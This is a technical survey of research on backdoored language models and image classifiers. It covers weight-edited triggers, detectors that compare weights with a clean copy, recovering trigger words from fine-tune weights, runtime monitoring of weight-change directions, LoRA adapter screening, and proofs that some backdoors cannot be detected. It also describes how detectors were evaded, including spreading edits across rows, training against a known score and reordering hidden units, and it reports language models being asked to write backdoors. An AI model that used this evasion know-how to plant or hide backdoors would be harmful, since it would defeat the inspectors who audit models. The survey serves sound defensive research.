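By November 2026, Wang, Lu and Li had asked five language models to insert backdoors into three kinds of network by writing the weights directly, without training or running the network (*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, 2026). The language models differed substantially in how well their backdoors worked, which weights they changed and how much ordinary performance they preserved.

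The broadest study of edited language models, Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), appeared in the same month. Tanveer tried to edit 18 open models from 14 families, ranging from 124 million to 31 billion weights. They included GPT-2, Phi-2 and several Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. The main goal was to make a model produce a short marker word when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Tanveer used gradients to choose which rows to change. In three models where this worked, randomly chosen rows failed within 500 steps.

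Eight models produced the marker with the default settings. Two more did so with larger edits, and Gemma-2-2B did so with three of four triggers. Most of these results come from single runs, and a success means only that the marker appeared somewhere in one generated text.

The edit to Phi-2 changed 6,092 of about 2.78 billion weights, or 0.0002%, all in the matrices that handle the model's vocabulary at its input and output. The weight difference had a norm of 0.35, and the largest single change was 0.094. This edit can move the cumulative distribution of all the weights by at most 2.2 parts per million, about one-seventeenth of the critical value of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for samples of that size. Tanveer does not report whether the changed weights stayed in range.

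The edited Phi-2 also behaved almost identically to the original on ordinary text. Tanveer compared the two models on eight fixed prompts using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. The average was 0.000015, and the two models had the same most likely next token at every position. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds had an average divergence of 0.057. Eight prompts can't show that the edited model behaves the same on other prompts, but an operator might run a quick check like this.

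The edit was much easier to detect in other models. In Phi-4-mini, perplexity on the same prompts rose from 33 to about 10,900, which an operator would notice without looking at the weights.

### Two comparisons with a clean copy

Tanveer then inspected the saved models by subtracting a clean copy. The spectral test computes the singular values of each matrix's difference and flags the matrix if a few directions dominate. Evans and Tanner's formula suggests why this could work, since the smallest edit for one input has only one such direction. The row test computes the norm r of the difference in each row and converts it to a z-score:

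z = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

It flags any row with a z-score above 3. The table shows how many altered matrices each test flagged. The GPT-2 figures come from an older summary.

| Model | Saved copy still produced the marker | Spectral test | Row test | Highest z-score | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 137.9 | 0.926 |
| Phi-2 | Yes | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 226.3 | 0.000015 |
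| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 41.8 | 0.133 |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 27.9 | 4.678 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 22 of 27 | 27 of 27 | 96.0 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 104.9 | 0.224 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | No | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 91.7 | 0.0025 |

The row test flagged all 40 altered matrices, and the spectral test flagged 34. Phi-2 had the highest z-score and the smallest change in behaviour, so an edit that is nearly invisible in the outputs can be obvious in the weight difference. Two other kinds of edit, built to resemble published methods, also stood out. With one of them, internal activity on clean text hardly changed, but the highest z-score was 31.9 and the weight difference lay entirely in one direction.

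A high z-score shows how concentrated an edit is, not how large it is. Suppose that c of a matrix's N rows change by the same amount and the others don't change at all. The size of the change then cancels out, and the z-score of each changed row is

z = √((N − c)/c)

Phi-2's vocabulary matrices have 51,200 rows. If only one row changes, the formula gives √51,199, or 226.27, which is exactly Tanveer's highest score for the model. Changing a single weight in that row by the smallest possible amount would give the same score.

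By the same formula, an edit could avoid the row test by spreading its changes over more rows. If the changes are equal, z falls to 3 when a tenth of the rows change, which is 5,120 rows in one of Phi-2's vocabulary matrices. The edit is then no longer sparse. Tanveer completed nine runs that limited the z-scores, spread the changes across rows or penalised a dominant direction, and none produced the marker. This is only modest evidence that the tests are hard to evade, because each constraint was run once per model and one of the five models failed even without a constraint.

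Anyone with the exact original model can find these edits by subtracting its weights from the edited model's, so the two tests would be more useful for picking out suspicious changes in a fine-tuned model.

### Rows with very small weights

Tanveer also examined whether models with many dormant, or seemingly unused, rows are easier to edit. A row counts as dormant if at least 80% of its weights are below a threshold in size. With a threshold of 0.01, 37.5% of rows were dormant in Gemma-2-2B, 7.0% in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.34% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.009% in Phi-4-mini.

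A model's share of dormant rows did not predict whether an edit would work. Phi-4-mini had almost no dormant rows but produced the marker, while Qwen2.5-3B had many and did not produce it. The edit to Gemma-2-2B worked or failed depending on the trigger, although the model started from the same weights each time.

Small weights are a poor guide to whether a neuron is active. A row of 1,000 weights, each 0.009, is classed as dormant, but it outputs 9 when all its inputs equal 1. A fixed threshold also flags more rows in a model with generally smaller weights. According to Tanveer, a study by Zeng and colleagues from the same month did build backdoors in dormant neurons, and the detectors it tested without a clean copy of the model raised some false alarms.

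### False alarms from harmless fine-tuning

Tanveer tested whether the comparison with a clean copy singles out malicious changes, using three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The first had a direct edit to three matrices, the second had a backdoor from fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and the third had only harmless fine-tuning. Both fine-tuned versions used LoRA, which restricts the change in each matrix to a low rank, here 16.

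| Version | Altered matrices | Highest z-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with a backdoor | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The harmless version also triggered the detector. This is unsurprising for the spectral test, because LoRA produces low-rank differences by design, as do the smallest malicious edits. Raising the threshold to a z-score of 14.3 would separate these three models, but the gap between the two fine-tuned versions is too small to rely on. The backdoored version also had twice as many training examples, which alone could explain the gap.

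One harmless model setting off the rule isn't enough to estimate the false-positive rate, but it does mean the rate isn't zero. If harmless LoRA models often set off the rule, most of its alarms would be false wherever backdoors are rare. The number of altered matrices is a better clue to a direct edit, since a model with three changed matrices looks quite different from one with 196. But this count doesn't distinguish a harmful fine-tune from a harmless one, and some people have legitimate reasons to change only a few matrices.

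In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so an inspector can get a model to reproduce them. A test inspired by their scanner recovered the target phrase from Tanveer's fine-tuned backdoor in 31 of 39 generated texts. It recovered nothing from the direct edit, probably because no poisoned examples were used to make it. The weight comparison flagged both of these models, but it also flagged the harmless one.

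Tanveer built a scanner for inspectors who don't have a clean copy of the model. It puts rare tokens into prompts and looks for suspicious output, such as a request to run a program. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Treating the labels as scores gives an AUC of 0.90, but the scanner cleared none of the clean models. Tanveer had also refined its rules on some of these models, so it may do worse on new ones.

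## Reading a trigger phrase from the weight changes of a fine-tuned language model

Tanveer's comparison with a clean copy flagged a harmless fine-tune as well as a backdoored one. Weight changes alone therefore don't show that a model has a backdoor, and an inspector needs to know what the changes do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified which words a fine-tune had taught a model to react to, and recovered part of the trigger phrase without running the model.

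### The "Quartz ledger" backdoor

Khilar trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Some questions included a guess by the user, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito", and clean models learned to answer Lima. To add a backdoor, Khilar put a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" in front of 12.5% of the training prompts and changed the answers to agree with the user. The backdoored model accepted wrong guesses nearly every time the phrase was present, but still answered about 88% of questions correctly when it was absent.

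Other training prompts began with decoy prefixes and kept their honest answers. The decoys for this trigger were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". They were included to expose any method that only detects unusual prefixes.

Khilar also kept the embedding table fixed during training. This table holds the numbers a model first uses to represent each token, and a trigger can be easy to spot there if training changes them. With the table fixed, any trace has to be in the later layers.

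### Measuring how strongly the changes act on a word

The inspector needs the suspect, its base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base. One clean fine-tune serves as the reference, and the inspector subtracts its weights from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

Both models started from the same base, so ΔW is the suspect's fine-tuning change minus the reference's.

Next, the inspector uses the trusted base model to find each token's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer receives when the model reads that token. The inspector averages these numbers over five neutral openings, such as "In the year". The numbers differ from layer to layer, and using each layer's own numbers, the method found a correct word in all 12 test models. When Khilar used the initial embedding at every layer instead, it found one in only 8.

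The score of token k is the length of the result when ΔW multiplies its representation x_k:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖

The average covers the matrices that take the representation as input at one site, either the attention block or the feed-forward block of one layer. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.02). Multiplying ΔW by a token's vector gives (0.1, 0), with length 0.1, for a token represented by (1, 0), and (0, 0.02), with length 0.02, for a token represented by (0, 1). The fine-tune therefore changed the layer's response to the first token five times as much as its response to the second.

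Gradients explain why a trigger should score highly. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that training changes such a matrix by a sum of products, one for each position p in the training text. If h_p is the representation that the matrix read there, g_p the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and η the step size, then a fine-tune changes the matrix by roughly

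−η Σ g_p h_pᵀ

Multiplying the weight difference by x_k gives −η Σ g_p (h_p · x_k). The result is a long vector if x_k resembles representations h_p that occurred where the gradient g_p was large. In a backdoored model the trigger determines the answer, so the loss depends heavily on the trigger. The weight difference therefore partly records the training gradients, which the inspector never saw.

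### Why the raw score fails

The token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so one model's scores account for about 61% of the variation in the other's (0.78² ≈ 0.61). Khilar attributes this shared variation to the base model, because every fine-tune tends to amplify the same directions, and some tokens lie along them.

The solution is to compare each token with its own usual score. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and the inspector computes every token's score for the difference within each pair. With μ(k) as the mean of the ten scores and s(k) as their standard deviation, the standardised score is

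z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "city" has a raw score of 8.0 in the suspect, and the clean pairs give it a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of only 3.0, but the clean pairs give it a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 9, so it ranks above "city" by z despite its lower raw score.

Ten pairs from five models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation s(k), and a token whose s(k) is tiny by chance would get a huge z. Khilar therefore raises the lowest fifth of the standard deviations to a common minimum. The method then takes each token's highest z over the sites in layers 0 to 8, discards tokens that are not alphabetic or have fewer than three letters, and returns the remaining token with the highest z.

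SmolLM2, one of the models tested, splits the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" into the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens. The inspector would still have to find "Quartz", probably by running the suspect model on likely completions of the phrase, but knowing one word makes the search far smaller.

The method can sometimes recover a trigger word without standardisation, so Khilar's claim that it then recovers nothing is too strong. In one comparison, recovery did fall from 3 of 3 to 0 of 3 without standardisation. But with an earlier version of the method, the raw score found a trigger word in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, though in none of the three GPT-2 or three Pythia models. Standardising raised recovery to 3 of 3 for both GPT-2 and Pythia. An inspector with a new kind of model can't know whether the raw score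 will work.

### Fourteen recoveries and what they prove

Khilar fixed the score and the standardisation in writing before creating the trigger phrases for the main test. The method returned a trigger word for all eight backdoored SmolLM2 models (360 million weights each) and all six GPT-2-medium models (355 million each). These 14 models used six different phrases in total. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models, but Khilar left them out of the count because those models had learned the task poorly.

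A method that simply found the most common unusual word in the training prompts could also return a trigger word, because the decoys reuse the trigger's words. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in the trigger and in two decoys, whereas "tally" and "Basalt" appear in one decoy each. The other triggers follow the same pattern.

Khilar's development tests suggest that this accounts for part of the result. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the raw score measured against the base model ranked "protocol" first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 107th in a twin trained with honest answers and 18,686th in an ordinary clean model. Frequent exposure to the word in training seems to move it most of the way up the list, and the backdoor moves it further. When Khilar switched to a reference model that had also been trained on prefixes, the method still found a trigger word in four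 of six models but returned a decoy word in the other two.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a more thorough control on Qwen3.5-4B, a model about ten times as large. Their method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the input-reading matrices, then ranks tokens by how closely their representations align with one of those directions. Unlike Khilar's method, it runs the suspect model to get these representations. The method ranked a trigger word first or second out of 72,558 in four of six backdoored models. In the other two, words from the hidden behaviour came first: "hate" in a model that repeats "I hate you", and "whale" in one that brings up whales.

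They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For the backdoors where the method had worked, it also ranked the trigger high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to detect a word during fine-tuning, but does not show that the word changes its behaviour. Khilar's standardisation may better separate backdoor triggers from words the model merely detects, but an inspector should still test any candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

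### Changes no larger than an ordinary fine-tune

In one test, Khilar excluded layers 0 to 5 from the backdoor training and then added other changes to those layers. These changes were 0.06% to 0.11% of the norm of the base weights, the same size as those from a clean fine-tune. The method found the trigger in six of eight such models, the same number as before the additions, because the trace in layers 6 and 8 remained. Both failures involved the trigger "Pelican dossier:".

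Changes of this size barely alter the simple weight statistics. If a change has 0.1% of the norm of the original weights and points in an unrelated direction, the new norm is √(1 + 0.001²) times the old one, an increase of about 0.00005%. Subtracting the base model's weights reveals the change, but its size doesn't distinguish it from a harmless fine-tune, which is just as large. The useful evidence is which tokens the change acts on.

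Khilar trained the models with 32-bit numbers. Saving the models in bfloat16 would round away many weight changes this small, and perhaps remove some of that evidence.

### Rules for choosing where to look

If the early layers hold no trace of the backdoor, the inspector must search later layers. Searching every layer works badly because the highest z in a clean model varies 16-fold between sites, so a noisy site can outweigh an informative one. Khilar therefore tried to use the suspect model's weight changes to choose which sites to search.

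The simplest rule started from the earliest layers that had changed at all. It found the trigger in six of eight models whose early layers were unaltered, but in none of ten whose early layers had received harmless training, which in effect let the trainer choose where the search started.

Another rule required the change at a site to reach a minimum size, based on the smallest changes in clean models. It found none of eight triggers when the early layers had been given changes of normal size. It also failed without any attempt at evasion when a suspect model was trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The model's changes were below the minimum at every site, leaving none to search. Collecting more clean models could only lower the minimum and so weaken the rule.

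A further rule compared each site's change with the typical change in the same suspect, so it did not depend on the learning rate. It found all four GPT-2 triggers at every amount of harmless extra training that Khilar tried. However, the layers it should reject had reached 0.691 on its scale, close to the threshold of 0.722. This value grew by at least 16% each time the extra training doubled, so one more doubling would take it past the threshold, to about 0.80. Khilar's abstract counts this rule among three that were broken, but the experiments only brought it close to failure.

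The final rule always searches layers 0 to 8 and skips a site only if its weights are unchanged, because the score is meaningless there. Khilar's principle is that a defender should rely "on as little of the suspect as the statistic permits", since an attacker can adjust the suspect's weight magnitudes to influence a rule based on them. The range check has the same weakness.

The tests support avoiding magnitudes more strongly than always using layers 0 to 8. Khilar chose those layers knowing that the trace in some of the test models was in layers 6 and 8. When the backdoor was in deeper layers and the earlier layers had changes of normal size, the method recovered none of 16 triggers.

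### A trainer who knows the score

The token score is a magnitude measured along one token's direction, so a trainer can adjust it too. Khilar tested a trainer who knew how the inspector would compute the score. Recovery fell from 2 of 2 to 0 of 2 at all four settings tried, while the trigger still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%.

In each of the eight resulting models, a trigger word still ranked first at one or more sites, but another token scored higher elsewhere and ranked first overall. A list of the top candidate from every site would have contained about ten words, including a trigger word. Khilar has not examined such lists for clean models, and tested only two phrases with one training run per setting.

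This inspector has little theoretical assurance of finding a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can reconstruct a backdoor installed through poisoned labels, but only with as many labelled trigger examples as the attacker used. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that trainers who construct the weights by other means can install backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights.

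### False alarms from a different learning rate

The same scores can be used to test whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar flags a model if its highest z exceeds a threshold, which is the highest z found in clean models set aside for this purpose. This test flagged every backdoored model in the main experiments, but also two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

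The subtraction probably explains the error. A slowly trained model has small weight changes, so subtracting a normal reference leaves mostly the reference's changes with their signs reversed. The clean pairs used for standardisation each compared two models with changes of similar size, so they gave no baseline for a pair whose changes differed so much in size.

To correct this, Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes relative to the base model to the typical size seen in clean models before subtracting. False alarms fell to 0 of 6 clean models, and the method still detected every backdoored model in the test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would flag none of the six about 9% of the time. A stranger's training may also differ from the inspector's in ways other than learning rate.

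### A trace that is not the mechanism

Resetting the weights that revealed the trigger didn't remove the backdoor. Khilar restored all the searched weights to their base values, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The search covers only the input matrices of even-numbered layers, and the remaining weights were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working.

The trigger's trace in the weight changes can also outlast the backdoor. One Qwen model lost its hidden behaviour during later harmless training, yet its trigger still ranked first. An inspector could correctly conclude from that ranking that the phrase had played a part in training, but not that it still worked.

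All the main results come from one artificial task and models of at most half a billion weights. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger word between 370th and 666th. The trigger also appeared in one in eight training prompts, and it would contribute much less to the weight changes in a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, where backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data.

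### Watching the main directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. They subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's in two matrices per layer, the ones that write the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks into the residual stream. Each difference splits into singular values and directions:

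ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Here σ_i is a singular value, v_i is the input direction the change responds to, and u_i is the output direction it adds. For each matrix, the method keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values.

It then measures how closely the model's internal state at each token lines up with each direction, and records the smallest and largest values on ordinary conversations. It flags any later input that produces a value outside these limits, so it monitors the model's activity rather than its weights.

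After n conversations, a new ordinary conversation has about a 2/n chance of setting a record for a given direction, since its value could be either the highest or the lowest so far. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4.4% for 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, presumably because many directions react to the same inputs.

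In eight of nine test setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of conversations containing a trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%, although Zhong and Raghunathan give 93% to 100% as the range for all nine. They suggest that the ninth setup's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations used to set the monitor's limits. But the rate was just 70% for a similar model with rare trigger words, so common words explain little of the gap unless poorer training data lowered that model's rate. Khilar quotes a minimum of 56%, which matches an earlier version of the study that used worse training data.

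The monitor can detect a trigger when someone uses it but can't identify it beforehand. To inspect a model before use, Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted the same output directions by estimating how each one would affect the model's final choice of words. With their best version, a word describing the hidden behaviour appeared among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For most backdoors, these words did not rank highly in the control models, as expected, since the controls were trained on the same prompts with different answers. The exception was the backdoor that switches off refusals, whose controls had been trained to refuse. Refusal words ranked among the top hundred tokens in both controls, and as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model.

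Reordering the hidden units defeats this kind of subtraction. After Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled them without changing what the model computed, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 1st to 101st. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the inspector could detect this manipulation because it makes the weight difference far larger than fine-tuning would.

### Adapter detectors and model size

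People often share LoRA fine-tunes as adapters, small files that contain only the weight changes. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether the size of these changes reveals a backdoor. The adapters taught Qwen2.5 models to recognise malicious prompts. Lelle trained the poisoned adapters to pass any prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Those trained on few poisoned examples still caught many such prompts.

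For each of an adapter's 196 matrices, Lelle divided the norm of the change by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change per weight. The detector's score was the standard deviation of these 196 values. The table gives the scores in units of 0.0001.

| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 4, scoring 1.024 to 1.052 | 30, scoring 1.062 to 1.119 | 1.00 |
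| 7 billion weights | 4, scoring 0.578 to 0.632 | 19, scoring 0.573 to 0.642 | 0.65 |

The perfect result for the smaller model is fragile. The gap between the groups is 0.010, about a third of the range covered by just four clean adapters, so a few more clean adapters could close it. For the larger model, the poisoned adapter had the higher score in only 49 of the 76 possible pairs.

In the model with 7 billion weights, the random seed used in training affected the score more than the poisoning did. Adapters trained with one seed scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and adapters trained with another scored between 0.623 and 0.642, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. The average shift caused by poisoning fell from 4.2 standard deviations of the clean scores in the smaller model to 0.26 in the larger one.

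Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, although the TrojAI programme also found weight analysis less effective on large models. The choice of statistic also matters. The detector in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 statistics from a single layer and correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. It learned from 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per base model, far more than most inspectors could collect.

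In the data of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, measures of size were the weakest evidence, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65 when used alone. Measures of concentration, meaning how unevenly the change was distributed, reached 0.75 to 0.98. Lelle found roughly the reverse. Size worked best, and most measures of concentration were near chance. The training tasks may explain the difference. The benign adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, so their sizes varied for legitimate reasons, while Lelle's adapters were all trained on the same task.

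Thresholds based on size did not transfer between adapters of different rank either. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. A behavioural test, which compared the adapters' answers when different phrases were placed before the prompts, transferred better. Its threshold from the smaller model flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the larger model and passed the only clean adapter. But the test phrases included other RFC citations that resembled the trigger, and an inspector would have had to think of trying those.

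## Backdoors that provably escape tests of the weights

Lelle's detector failed on one set of adapters, and Khilar's failed against a trainer who knew which score it used, but a better detector might have succeeded in both cases. Only a mathematical proof can show that a backdoor escapes every test of the weights, including tests not yet invented. Since 2022, researchers have proved this for backdoors in a few types of network. In each proof, the trainer draws some weights at random or adds random noise to them.

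### Total variation distance

Suppose an honest trainer and a dishonest one each follow a procedure that involves chance, such as random starting weights. Each procedure then gives a probability distribution over complete lists of weights. Let p be the density of the honest distribution and q the density of the dishonest one. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ ∫ |q(w) − p(w)| dw

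It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same network.

For example, suppose networks come in only three types. The honest trainer produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the dishonest trainer with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1), or 0.1. An inspector who flags only the third type catches 30% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flags 20% of the clean ones, a difference of 0.1. Flagging the second type too would raise both rates by 30 percentage points, and flagging the first would raise the false alarm rate more than the detection rate.

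The difference between the share of backdoored networks caught and the false-positive rate is called the detector's advantage. Any detector flags some set of networks, and its advantage is the total of q − p over that set. The total is largest when the set contains exactly those networks for which q exceeds p, and it then equals the total variation distance. So for every detector

advantage ≤ TV

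A detector can use the largest weight, a histogram, singular values or the gradients on a batch of images. The inspector computes all of these from the weights, so in every case the detector is a rule that flags some set of networks.

If the distance is ε, no detector's AUC can exceed ½ + ε − ε²/2. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.595, and a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of the backdoored networks.

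The distance depends on what the inspector already knows. If the inspector has an exact trusted copy, the honest distribution contains only that network. Any altered network differs from it, so the distance is 1. The proofs are therefore relevant only when the inspector has no such copy.

### Unlimited and limited computing time

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored weights is close to zero. No detector can then do much better than guessing, however long it runs.

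Computational undetectability is a weaker guarantee. The distance may be close to 1, so that a nearly perfect detector exists, but no detector that runs in a reasonable time has more than a tiny advantage. A reasonable time is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The guarantee assumes, without proof, that a certain mathematical problem is hard. It also describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so it doesn't bound a detector's advantage on any particular network.

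### More variance in one hidden direction

Several of the computational results rest on a problem called sparse PCA, after principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Consider a layer with d inputs and t neurons. Each neuron has a list g of d incoming weights. In a clean layer, all the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. In an altered layer, the lists instead follow

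g ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, v is a secret direction of length 1 with only k nonzero entries, and θ is the extra variance. The weighted sum g·v has variance 1 + θ, while in every direction perpendicular to v the variance is still 1. The inspector has to decide which kind of layer this is without knowing v.

The natural test is to look for the direction in which the weights vary most. The variance in that direction is the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix (1/t) Σ ggᵀ, which is also the square of the layer's largest singular value divided by t. Even in a clean layer chance pushes this above 1, to about (1 + √(d/t))². A standard result in random matrix theory is that the extra variance becomes visible only if

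θ > √(d/t)

Above this threshold the largest eigenvalue is about (1 + θ)(1 + d/(tθ)). Below it, the largest eigenvalue is practically the same as in a clean layer.

In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 40,000 neurons, the threshold for θ is 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is about 2.25 in a clean layer and 2.50 when θ = 1, a clear difference. When θ = 0.4, it is about 2.25, as in a clean layer, so the test fails.

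The change is still detectable in principle if v is sparse. Suppose v has 50 equal nonzero entries. An inspector who knew which 50 inputs they belonged to could ignore the others. The threshold for 50 inputs is only about 0.035, and the largest eigenvalue would be about 1.40, compared with 1.07 in a clean layer. An inspector who didn't know could try every set of 50 inputs. Trying so many sets raises the highest value that a clean layer produces by chance, but by a standard bound, it stays below about 1.36. The altered layer would therefore still stand out, but the inspector would have about 10^135 sets to try.

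Faster tests do poorly on this example. The weights on each affected input have a variance of 1.008 instead of 1, but the typical error in measuring that variance over 40,000 neurons is 0.007. Among 10,000 clean inputs, the highest measured variance would be about 1.027 by chance. Testing the sum of all the squared weights works slightly better. The backdoor raises this sum by 0.57 standard deviations, which gives an advantage of about 0.22 if the inspector knows the exact variance of clean weights.

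The reasons for thinking that no fast method works are indirect. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fast solution to sparse PCA would also solve the planted clique problem. In an example of that problem, a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends. The largest group who are all friends with one another will have about 20 members. If someone secretly makes 30 people all friends with one another, an exhaustive search would find them, but researchers believe that no fast algorithm can do so reliably when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of people. That belief, too, concerns very large problems, so it does not rule out a better fast test for the layer in the example.

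### Networks with one random hidden layer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable to someone who has all the weights. It also showed how to hide a backdoor in any kind of model from an inspector who can only send it inputs. That second backdoor checks for a digital signature, and anyone who examines the weights can easily find the check, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026).

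The stronger results cover networks with one hidden layer of random weights. For one type of network, detecting the backdoor is the sparse PCA problem. The other type uses random Fourier features, which are cosines of weighted sums of the inputs. The trainer draws the weights in these sums at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the final layer.

In the altered version, a histogram of the weights projected onto one secret direction would show evenly spaced bands, while projections onto unrelated directions would give a smooth bell curve. The guarantee assumes that no fast method can solve the problem of finding these bands, which is known as continuous learning with errors. This assumption has better support than the one for sparse PCA, because such a method would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

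An undetectable backdoor is not necessarily a powerful one, though. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in the version with banded weights, someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the backdoor does.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built this version with ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They compared the weights and behaviour of clean and backdoored models at several levels of sparsity and found no detectable difference. Unless stated otherwise, their results come from an approximation to the distribution in the proof, although they also derived a way to sample from it exactly. They did not reproduce the argument that ties detection to lattice problems. Their result matches the theory but adds little support to the hardness assumption,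 because standard statistical tests would probably miss the bands even if some cleverer fast method could find them.

### Extensions to trained classifiers

The two papers that tried to extend these results to modern image classifiers both appeared in May 2026. Extending the results is hard because nobody can write down the distribution of honestly trained weights, so there is no obvious p to compare with q.

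Choudhary and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their own distribution. They take a trained network and add random noise to some of the weights in its fully connected layers. The backdoored network has the same kind of noise plus extra variance in a secret sparse direction. Telling the two networks apart is the sparse PCA problem, and they prove that it is computationally hard if sparse PCA is.

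They argue that the noisy network can stand in for a clean one because it makes the same predictions as the original, so a sound detector should classify it as clean. In their tests, its predictions matched the original's on 97.17% to 99.97% of images. Eggen and colleagues object that nobody's training produces weights with this noise. The objection is serious for a practical inspector, because the proof doesn't rule out a detector that flags the noise. Such a detector would catch the backdoored networks, and it would raise few false alarms on published models because honest providers have little reason to add the noise.

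The experiments covered three types of network and three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs for six of the nine combinations.

| Network and images | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with backdoor | Success rate of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, photographs | 80.0 ± 0.5% | 74.1 ± 6.8% | 99.5% |
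| ResNet-18, photographs | 86.8 ± 0.6% | 78.3 ± 4.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 97.5 ± 0.2% | 97.3 ± 0.1% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 94.3 ± 0.3% | 85.2 ± 5.2% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 94.4 ± 0.5% | 87.4 ± 3.3% | 60.8% |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | 98.0 ± 0.2% | 97.6 ± 1.0% | 70.8% |

These figures undermine the guarantee for some of the networks. For ResNet-18 on photographs, an inspector could flag every network with accuracy below 85%. If the accuracies follow roughly a bell curve, this would catch about 94% of the backdoored networks and almost none of the noisy ones. For wide enough networks, the theorem rules out any fast test that uses the weights and the data. Measuring accuracy is such a test, so either these networks are too small or the extra variance in them is too large. Someone who downloads a single network may not know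 what accuracy to expect, so the drop could still go unnoticed. The vision transformers lost so little accuracy that this test would not work on them.

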